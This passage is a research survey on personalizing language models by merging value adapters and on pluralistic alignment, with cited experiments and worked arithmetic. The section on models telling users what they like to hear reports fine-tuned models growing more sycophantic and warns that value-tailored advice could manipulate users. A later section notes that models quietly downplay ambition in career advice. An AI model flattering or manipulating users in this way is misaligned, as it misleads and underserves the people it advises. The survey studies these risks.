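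The researchers trained one adapter for each value, using DPO on pairs of answers that did and didn't express it. For each question, a language model rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's priority score for that value and combines the adapters for the two values with the highest products. Suppose a user asks whether to take a better job far from an elderly parent. The user scores +1.0 on caring for family, +0.6 on achievement and −0.8 on tradition, relative to their own average. If the relevance ratings are 1, 1 and 0.5, the products are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.4, so the system combines the adapters for caring and achievement.

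A developer can also let the data determine what the scales are. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of shared reward functions from many people's choices, then describes each user's reward as a weighted sum of them:

reward for user u = w₁ × shared reward 1 + w₂ × shared reward 2 + …

A new user's few comparisons only have to determine the weights *w* on the shared rewards. To find these rewards, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) puts everyone's choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. It then looks for a few patterns that reproduce most of the table, just as a few dimensions of taste might explain most movie ratings. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates what users have in common from where they differ, which should make such rewards easier to interpret.

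These methods produce a personal reward model, so a developer still needs a language model that follows it. *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) builds one by training a specialist for each kind of preference in advance, then learning each user's coefficients for combining them from feedback during use. The method can combine either the specialists' outputs or their weights. The paper also proves a limit on how far the combined model's outputs fall short of those of a model trained for that user, but this limit doesn't shrink to zero even when the specialists can reproduce the ideal model's outputs exactly.

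### Is merging better than a prompt?

A developer can also write "this user is religious and likes short answers" in the prompt. This takes almost no work to set up, and the user can read, correct or delete the description. It works with models whose weights are private, and it still works if the developer switches models, whereas adapters fit only the reference model they came from. Commercial chatbots mostly personalize this way. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep a persistent memory of their users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds that the approach becomes more practical as models can read longer prompts.

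Weights also take up no room in the prompt, which saves computation on every request, and they can capture tastes that people show in their choices but can't put into words.

The largest test with real people favored changing a model's weights. Kirk and colleagues invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. Half of them got a prompted version with 70 billion weights instead. The table shows how often people preferred each version's first answer, and how its rating on a 100-point scale after a full conversation compared with the original model's.

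| Version | Chosen after the first answer (%) | Rating compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, plus a code for each user | 31.8 | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0 | – |
| Original model with a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 |

The prompts made people like the model less, in large part because its answers were shorter. Kirk and colleagues note that they used small models and did not optimize the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better on the strongest models.

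The test is also only indirect evidence for merging. The system built each user's code from shared parts with coefficients for that user, but the codes were ten learned vectors placed in front of the text rather than adapters. Personalization added only 1.5 points over training on everyone's ratings. The participants may have agreed about most of what makes a good answer, or the topics they raised may already have given the model enough information about them.

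How well a prompt personalizes a model depends heavily on how the prompt is written. *ProTTT* (2026), which keeps its memory of each user in weights, found that adding only a text profile to the prompt gave worse results than no personalization on several tasks. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewrites the profile to suit each task. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised accuracy on creative tasks from 59.1% to 73.9% using less than a quarter of the original profile's text, but made no difference on knowledge tasks. A merge that outperforms a prompt containing a user's entire profile may therefore not outperform a better-written prompt.

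Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment is the fairest comparison, because the prompt and the adapters use the same two values. They tested Llama 3.1 on invented dilemmas, using the profiles of 152 real people. A language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, and the table shows the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities. Another model rated the quality of the reasoning from 1 to 5.

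| Method | Match with the user's values | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Relevant values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values' adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Both | 0.52 | 3.41 |

A well-chosen prompt and the adapters did equally well on their own. Combining them worked much better but made reasoning somewhat worse. Human readers saw a smaller decline, rating the combined method 3.88 and the original model 4.10. The researchers also asked people how strongly the answers expressed the chosen values, but only for the prompt. It raised those ratings by 0.19 on a six-point scale, a much smaller effect than the correlations suggest. A match with someone's values also doesn't show that they would find the advice helpful, which the study did not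 set out to measure.

It therefore makes sense to start with a short prompt containing only what is relevant to the question, and to add a merge if it improves on that. The case for merging is strongest when people give plenty of feedback but can't explain their tastes, or when the system handles so many requests that long prompts become expensive. Most of the evidence for personalizing weights comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models follow written instructions better.

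### Who can see the preferences?

Private adapters have a clear privacy advantage because users can keep them, whereas prompts usually send personal details to the company that runs the model. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) measures what it takes to train an adapter on a phone, where the user's history already is.

Sui and colleagues point out that storing only a few coefficients leaves less to protect. But if the adapters are labelled, even ten coefficients might reveal that a user is devout, cares little about equality and wants to be flattered. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard value profiles as sensitive personal data and think they should be used only with the user's consent, which the user should be able to withdraw.

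Borrowed adapters also raise a privacy problem, because they contain what the model learned from another user's history. Tan, Liu and Jiang share only pieces of each adapter, partly because whole adapters might leak personal data. If one of the 50 representative users later wanted to withdraw, the system would have to rebuild every merge that used pieces of their adapter.

People also care how the system learns their preferences. Participants in *PRISM-X* gave methods that rely on their explicit judgments an acceptability rating of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or psychological traits. Sliders and comparisons both rely on explicit judgments.

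### Models that tell users what they like to hear

Learning from people's choices can also reinforce their weaknesses, such as a liking for flattery. The fine-tuned models in *PRISM-X* were more sycophantic than the others, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and did more to build a relationship with the user. People rewarded both tendencies. Among answers of the same length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher. Flattery also tended to build up during conversations, since more of it from either the user or the model predicted more from the other in the next turn.

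This sycophancy came from training on ratings in general, and the model without user codes was fine-tuned in the same way. Personal coefficients could make it worse. If a shared adapter produces more flattering answers, users who enjoy flattery will keep choosing them, and their coefficients for that adapter will rise even though no one asked for a flattering model. Developers can reduce the risk by testing each adapter for sycophancy before adding it to the library.

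Personalized advice on values has a similar problem even when the model is polite and honest. The person deciding about the distant job would hear the arguments from caring and achievement, which they already find convincing, and little about tradition. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that such advice is likely to be more persuasive, so a company or campaign could use the same profile to manipulate the user. They think a better method can't remove this risk, because the persuasion comes from the personalization itself. They suggest telling users when the system has tailored an answer to their values.

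### What users should not be able to turn down

Users can reasonably have full control over length, tone and how much religion appears in replies, because they are the ones affected. The argument for limits is strongest when other people could be harmed. For example, a model ought not to follow a user's preference for less harmlessness when the user wants help threatening a neighbor. Limits on accuracy are harder to set, because a novelist may want a model that invents freely, but a user who turns accuracy down for medical questions could be badly hurt and might pass the bad advice on to others.

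Setting a value's coefficient to zero can also make the merged model worse on that value than the reference model. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the reference model scored −0.52 on harmlessness and the model trained only for helpfulness scored −2.56. A user who moved the harmlessness slider to zero would therefore get a much less safe model than the one the developer started with. An equal merge of the helpfulness and harmlessness models scored −0.01. If the score changes linearly with the coefficient, harmlessness needs a coefficient of about 0.4 to match the reference model.

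A minimum coefficient is therefore a poor safeguard by itself, since its effect depends on which other adapters are in the merge. It would be safer to set a minimum standard for the merged model's behavior, which the developer could enforce by testing merges across the range users can reach and blocking the settings that fail. With ten adapters there are too many merges to test them all, so a separate filter that checks the answers would still be useful.

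Models already have limits that nobody chose in this way. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, users who put power, status or achievement first generally got answers that matched their values less well, whichever method the researchers used. The researchers suspect that the model's usual training makes it cautious and considerate, and that these tendencies are easier to strengthen than to reverse. That may be welcome when a user wants power over others, but ambition is a respectable value, and a model that plays it down in career advice without saying so serves some users badly.

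Whether a limit can be enforced also depends on who holds the adapters. A company that merges them on its own servers can refuse some settings, but a user who has the model and the adapters on a phone can choose any coefficients. Limits are therefore hardest to enforce when merging happens on the user's device, which is also the design that best protects privacy.

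## Which kinds of pluralism can a merged model deliver?

Personal merges give each user a separate model, but a single model that serves a whole population has to handle disagreement within it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways it might do so.

A model has Overton pluralism if it covers the full range of reasonable views in a single answer. A view counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it without settling the matter, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a view that someone specifies. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

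Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Explains all three positions in every answer |
| Steerable | Answers from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility |
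| Distributional | Gives one position per conversation, in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20% |

The three aims suit different jobs. Someone who wants advice may prefer to see every position, while a researcher simulating a survey needs the right proportions. The aims can conflict, since a model that explains all three positions every time gives answers that don't vary as the residents' do. Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton pluralism can give weak views false balance, that steering can reduce groups to stereotypes, and that a distributional model will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

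### Steering a merge

A merge is steerable if its coefficients can change for each group or user, for example through sliders or comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues list model soups among the promising ways to let people set their own trade-offs. A single fixed merge isn't steerable in this sense, though a prompt may still steer it toward a particular view.

Steering by coefficients also assumes that people can trade one value against another. Many philosophers who call themselves value pluralists deny this. Sorensen and colleagues accept that their proposed tests of steerable trade-offs, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with this view.

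Wu and Bodhwani stress that a model's answers have to get closer to the target group's, not just change. Suppose 60% of a group would say yes to a question, and a model says yes 50% of the time. After the developer steers it towards the group, it says yes 95% of the time. The model has moved in the right direction, but its distance from the group has grown from 10 percentage points to 35. Merging could easily cause the same overshoot, because training with a weak KL penalty turns a group's mild preference into a near-certainty.

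*Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) tested whether arithmetic on a model's weights can switch its priorities. The study used 12,000 dilemmas, mostly written by GPT-4o, that each set two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) against each other. Agarwal and Choudhury trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights to favor one value in a pair, then tried to reverse the preference without further training.

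Subtracting the whole delta from the reference model produced garbage. The delta contained both the preference and the ability to answer such questions at all, which the original models lacked. To separate the two, the researchers averaged the deltas of two models trained on opposite sides of another dilemma. The opposed preferences should roughly cancel, leaving the shared skill. They kept the part of the first delta that matched this skill and reversed the rest.

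The reversed models with 3 billion weights reached at least 97% of the accuracy of models trained directly for the opposite preference, except on honesty against justice in Hindi, where they reached 85%. The smaller models generally reached at least 80%, while guessing would have reached about half. The averaged delta of two opposed models worked as a source of skill without a preference, so an equal merge of the two may answer competently while favoring neither side. The researchers did not examine such a merge's answers separately.

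Merging deltas failed to combine their preferences. For example, a delta for honesty over justice and another for justice over autonomy should together produce a model that puts honesty over autonomy, but the results were close to random even after an extensive search for good coefficients. The deltas were almost unrelated, with angles above 80 degrees between them. A steerable merge may therefore offer only the priorities that someone trained for. Training for each pair of values would soon become impractical, since ten values form 45 pairs. Training one adapter per value, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did, avoids that problem.

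### Matching an 80/20 population

Suppose 80% of a population belongs to a group whose model outputs "yes" to a question with probability 0.95, and the other 20% to a group whose model outputs "yes" with probability 0.05. If each model matches its group, the whole population says yes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the time.

A mixture with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 also says yes 77% of the time. Geometric pooling, the rule that follows from the usual training goal, multiplies the odds instead. The odds of a yes are 19 to 1 for the larger group and 1 to 19 for the smaller one, so the pooled odds are

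19^0.8 × (1/19)^0.2 = 19^0.6 ≈ 5.9

This gives a yes about 85% of the time. The share of the minority answer, no, falls from 23% to 15%, a drop of more than a third.

Stronger training makes the loss much worse. If the reference model was neutral and the developer halved β, the two models would say yes with probabilities of about 0.997 and 0.003. The mixture would still say no 20% of the time, but the pool only 3%.

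A developer could try to correct the pool by changing its coefficients. Lowering the majority's coefficient from 0.8 to about 0.71 restores the original 77%, but the right coefficient depends on the question. If the two models' probabilities of answering yes were 0.99 and 0.30, the population's figure would be about 85%, and matching it would require a coefficient of about 0.48.

Merging the weights guarantees neither 77% nor 85%. It would give the pool's 85% in two of the small networks described earlier, one where the models differ only in a linear final layer and one where each group's training uses its own hidden unit. Real networks are more complicated, and merging them could give a result above or below 85%.

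A simpler way to get 77% is to keep both models and draw one at random for each conversation, choosing the majority's model 80% of the time. This takes about as much computation per answer as a merge and, with adapters, little extra storage. The main argument for merging, that it avoids running every model, is therefore weak when the goal is distributional pluralism.

### What the measurements show

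No published study seems to have merged different groups' models and compared the merged model's answers, on its own, with those of the combined population. *Cultural Palette* compared a system's answers with national surveys, but merging was only one part of that system, and the merging coefficients changed with each prompt.

The closest measurement comes from *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025), which merged pretrained models with versions of the same models tuned to be helpful and follow instructions. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the tuned one. A merge can therefore predict that spread better than either of the models it combines. However, these two models represent stages of training rather than different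 groups, and the reported score is for the best merge, not one with coefficients fixed in advance.

The merge probably helped because instruction tuning makes models overconfident. On a set of difficult science questions, the models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after tuning, without a matching gain in accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues found a similar effect on opinion questions, where the distance between the answers of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and those of people in the United States rose from 0.37 to 0.53 after tuning (0 is a perfect match). *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their pretrained versions in all ten comparisons, and that a different kind of training often fixed this.

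Value-specific models usually start from a tuned model, so they may inherit its overconfidence even before merging. Including the pretrained model in the merge might restore some of the spread in its answers, but could also undo some of the safety training. Hu and colleagues found that toxicity rose as their merges moved towards the pretrained model.

A single distance score isn't enough to judge the result. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose. They recommend checking separately whether the model still gives rare but credible answers, which is especially important for merges that behave like a geometric pool.

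A match with the whole population can also hide errors about the groups within it. If 80% of one group and 20% of another equally large group choose option A, a model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall figure of 50%. A merge with adjustable coefficients therefore needs to be tested at each group's setting against that group's own answers.

### Several views in one answer

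Averaging is least suited to Overton pluralism. Suppose one model learned from residents who want many more car-free streets, and another from residents who want none. Each learned to argue for its own side, and neither was trained to write that residents disagree. Combining the models through a mixture, a geometric pool or an average of their weights does not reward answers that set out several positions.

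The merged model could present several views in one answer if its parents already did, but that behavior would come from their training. Sorensen and colleagues suggest another option, which is to approximate the range of views by sampling many answers and collecting the different views in them. This works less well if the merged model behaves like a pool rather than a mixture. In the 80/20 example, ten answers from the pool would miss the minority view 21% of the time, compared with 7% for the mixture. A further step would also have to combine the ten answers into one.

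Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, give that job to a separate model. They fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, from news outlets and from social media. These community models write comments on the user's question, and a main model, such as ChatGPT, uses the comments differently for each aim:

1. For Overton pluralism, it reads all six comments and summarizes them in one answer.
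2. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested view and answers on that basis.
3. For distributional pluralism, it works out its answer probabilities six times, once with each comment, and averages them in proportion to the communities' shares of the population. This is a mixture.

The system never averages weights, so it also works with main models whose weights are private. The table compares it with the main model alone and with prompting for diverse perspectives. The accuracy tests measure steerable pluralism. The system must judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could do either, and predict how most people in a given US group would answer a survey question. The last test measures distributional pluralism as the distance between the system's answers and national survey results, so lower is better.

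| Test | Main model | Alone | Prompted | With community models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a value (%) | LLaMA-2 13B | 21.0 | 27.9 | 52.2 |
| | ChatGPT | 60.0 | 65.9 | 73.0 |
| Answering as a group (%) | LLaMA-2 13B | 44.8 | 45.6 | 50.8 |
| | ChatGPT | 53.1 | 48.9 | 56.4 |
| Distance from national surveys | LLaMA-2 13B | 0.322 | 0.337 | 0.286 |
| | ChatGPT | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

The community models improved every result in the table, but the prompt sometimes made results worse. The team measured Overton pluralism by counting how many of the values relevant to a situation appeared in the answer. With LLaMA-2, the system covered 28% more of these values than the best alternative, and with ChatGPT it covered 50% more. Human judges also found its answers more pluralistic. But the ChatGPT version still mentioned only 29% of the listed values, which rose to 38% when the team added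 community models for different continents.

Summarizing also loses views. On average, only 51% of the communities' comments were reflected at all in the final answer, and about a third of its sentences contained material that no community model had supplied. The share of comments reflected was higher for social media posts (58%) than for news (45%).

A model can also raise its coverage by listing more positions, since it will eventually include the ones people hold. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the model's positions that people actually hold. If people hold three positions and a model lists four, including two of those three, its coverage is 67% and its validity is 50%. Only 4 of the 38 tests of pluralism that Wu and Bodhwani classified concerned Overton pluralism, while 18 concerned distributional pluralism and 16 steerable pluralism.

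Running six extra models for every question takes a lot of compute. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) instead train one small model to set out several perspectives without a separate summarizer. For a developer who wants Overton answers from a single set of weights, this is more direct than merging.

### Do the models represent their groups?

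The community models did less well in later tests. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, repeated the national survey test with four newer models and 28,763 country-question pairs. On three of the four models, the community models beat a prompt that only named the country. On Mistral-7B they did slightly worse, with a distance of 0.329 against 0.322 for the prompt.

Most of the problems arose on questions that divided people. In one case, no answer had more than 30% support, but the system still put most of its probability on a single option. A mixture should preserve disagreement among its components, but if they all favor the same answer, their average will too.

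Their own method builds many demographic groups for each question and has a model write several different perspectives for each group. This reduced the distance to between 0.267 and 0.287. Allowing only one perspective per group increased it, from 0.211 to 0.314 in one comparison. Merging one model per group also risks treating each group's members as if they all agreed, unless each model has learned the spread of opinion within its group.

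Wu and colleagues also found that weighting all the groups equally matched the surveys slightly better than weighting them by population. On Phi-3.5, for example, the distance from the survey results was 0.267 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights. Predictions for the larger groups tended to have larger errors, so population weights gave more influence to the worse predictions. In the 80/20 example, population weights give exactly the right answer only because each model matches its group exactly.

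Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, criticizes *Modular Pluralism* for assuming that each community model represents its community well, which Jo calls a strong assumption that is difficult to test. The criticism seems fair, since readers of a left-leaning newspaper may not answer a survey as its columnists would. It applies equally to the models in a merge, because choosing the merging coefficients carefully can't make up for a model that misrepresents its group.

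Jo's alternative is to train on people's actual answers. The study used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. For each question, training moved the model's probabilities towards the shares of people who chose each option. The study measured how far probability would have to move along the ordered options to match the human answers.

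| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| Original model, probabilities evened out by one fixed amount | 0.17 |
| Trained on survey answers, tested on new questions | 0.13 |
| Original model, probabilities adjusted separately for each question | 0.11 |

The last method isn't usable in practice because it needs the real answers to every question. Evening out the model's probabilities, shown in the second row, accounted for more than half of the improvement from training, so much of the original error came from overconfidence rather than a lack of information about what people think. A developer could try this correction on a merged model before anything more elaborate.

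When Jo trained the model on one of eight topics and tested it on the others, its answers matched people's more closely in nearly every case. Training on politics or on COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions.

Open-ended answers were much harder to match. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people name, for example, something they read besides books. On new questions, training reduced the share of probability in the wrong place only from about 74% to 67%. That is a poor result for matching a population's answers in ordinary conversation, where people would use a merged model.

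Training also had side effects. The model trained on surveys lost general knowledge on almost all of the topics shown. The one trained on *Family Feud* gained some, but it left about one in three of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines. If developers trained a separate adapter on each group's answers and merged the adapters, the merged model might inherit such faults along with the opinions.

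Jo trained one model for the whole population, so no merging was necessary. Training a single model is probably better when a survey covers everyone the model will serve. Separate models are more useful when groups want to keep their data private or when the population's makeup may change.

### Can a group see where its view went?

Critics can object that a merge hides disagreement. Once a developer has averaged two groups' weights, neither group can point to the part of the model that contains its view. In Feng and colleagues' system, the main model's response omits a community's comment about half the time, but anyone who can read the comments can see what is missing.

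Testing the merged model's answers only partly addresses the objection. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models make decisions the way particular organizations do. In one domain, models with very different decision processes were about equally accurate, so their outputs alone didn't reveal whose values they were applying. Similarly, a merged model might usually give the answers a group wants, but for reasons that could lead it to give unwanted answers to difficult questions.

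Defenders of merging can reply that the usual alternative, a single reward model for everyone, is less transparent, because the balance between groups depends on who the annotators were and how the developer mixed their data. Sorensen and colleagues point out that developers often trade helpfulness against harmlessness implicitly in this way. They want anyone who combines objectives to do so explicitly and to report the score on each one. Merging makes the balance easy to disclose, since a developer can publish the merge coefficients, such as 0.8 and 0.2.

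Publishing the reference model and the adapters would allow a stronger check. A group could rebuild the merge without its own adapter, ask both versions the same questions and see what its adapter had changed. With a single reward model, the group would need the original data and a new training run to make the same comparison.

The reply is convincing as a comparison with a hidden reward, but published coefficients can also mislead. Someone who sees a coefficient of 0.2 for a minority may expect the minority's answer about a fifth of the time. In the 80/20 example, a merge that behaved like a pool would give that answer 15% of the time, or 3% with the same coefficients if the developer had trained the models harder. Developers should therefore publish how often each group's answers appear and how well the merge scores for each group.

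They should also explain what the proportions are for. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between estimating what a population thinks and deliberately changing the balance, for instance to give neglected views more weight. Either can be legitimate, but if a merged model answers yes 85% of the time when the population would answer yes 77% of the time, the minority deserves to know whether someone chose that result or the arithmetic produced it by accident.
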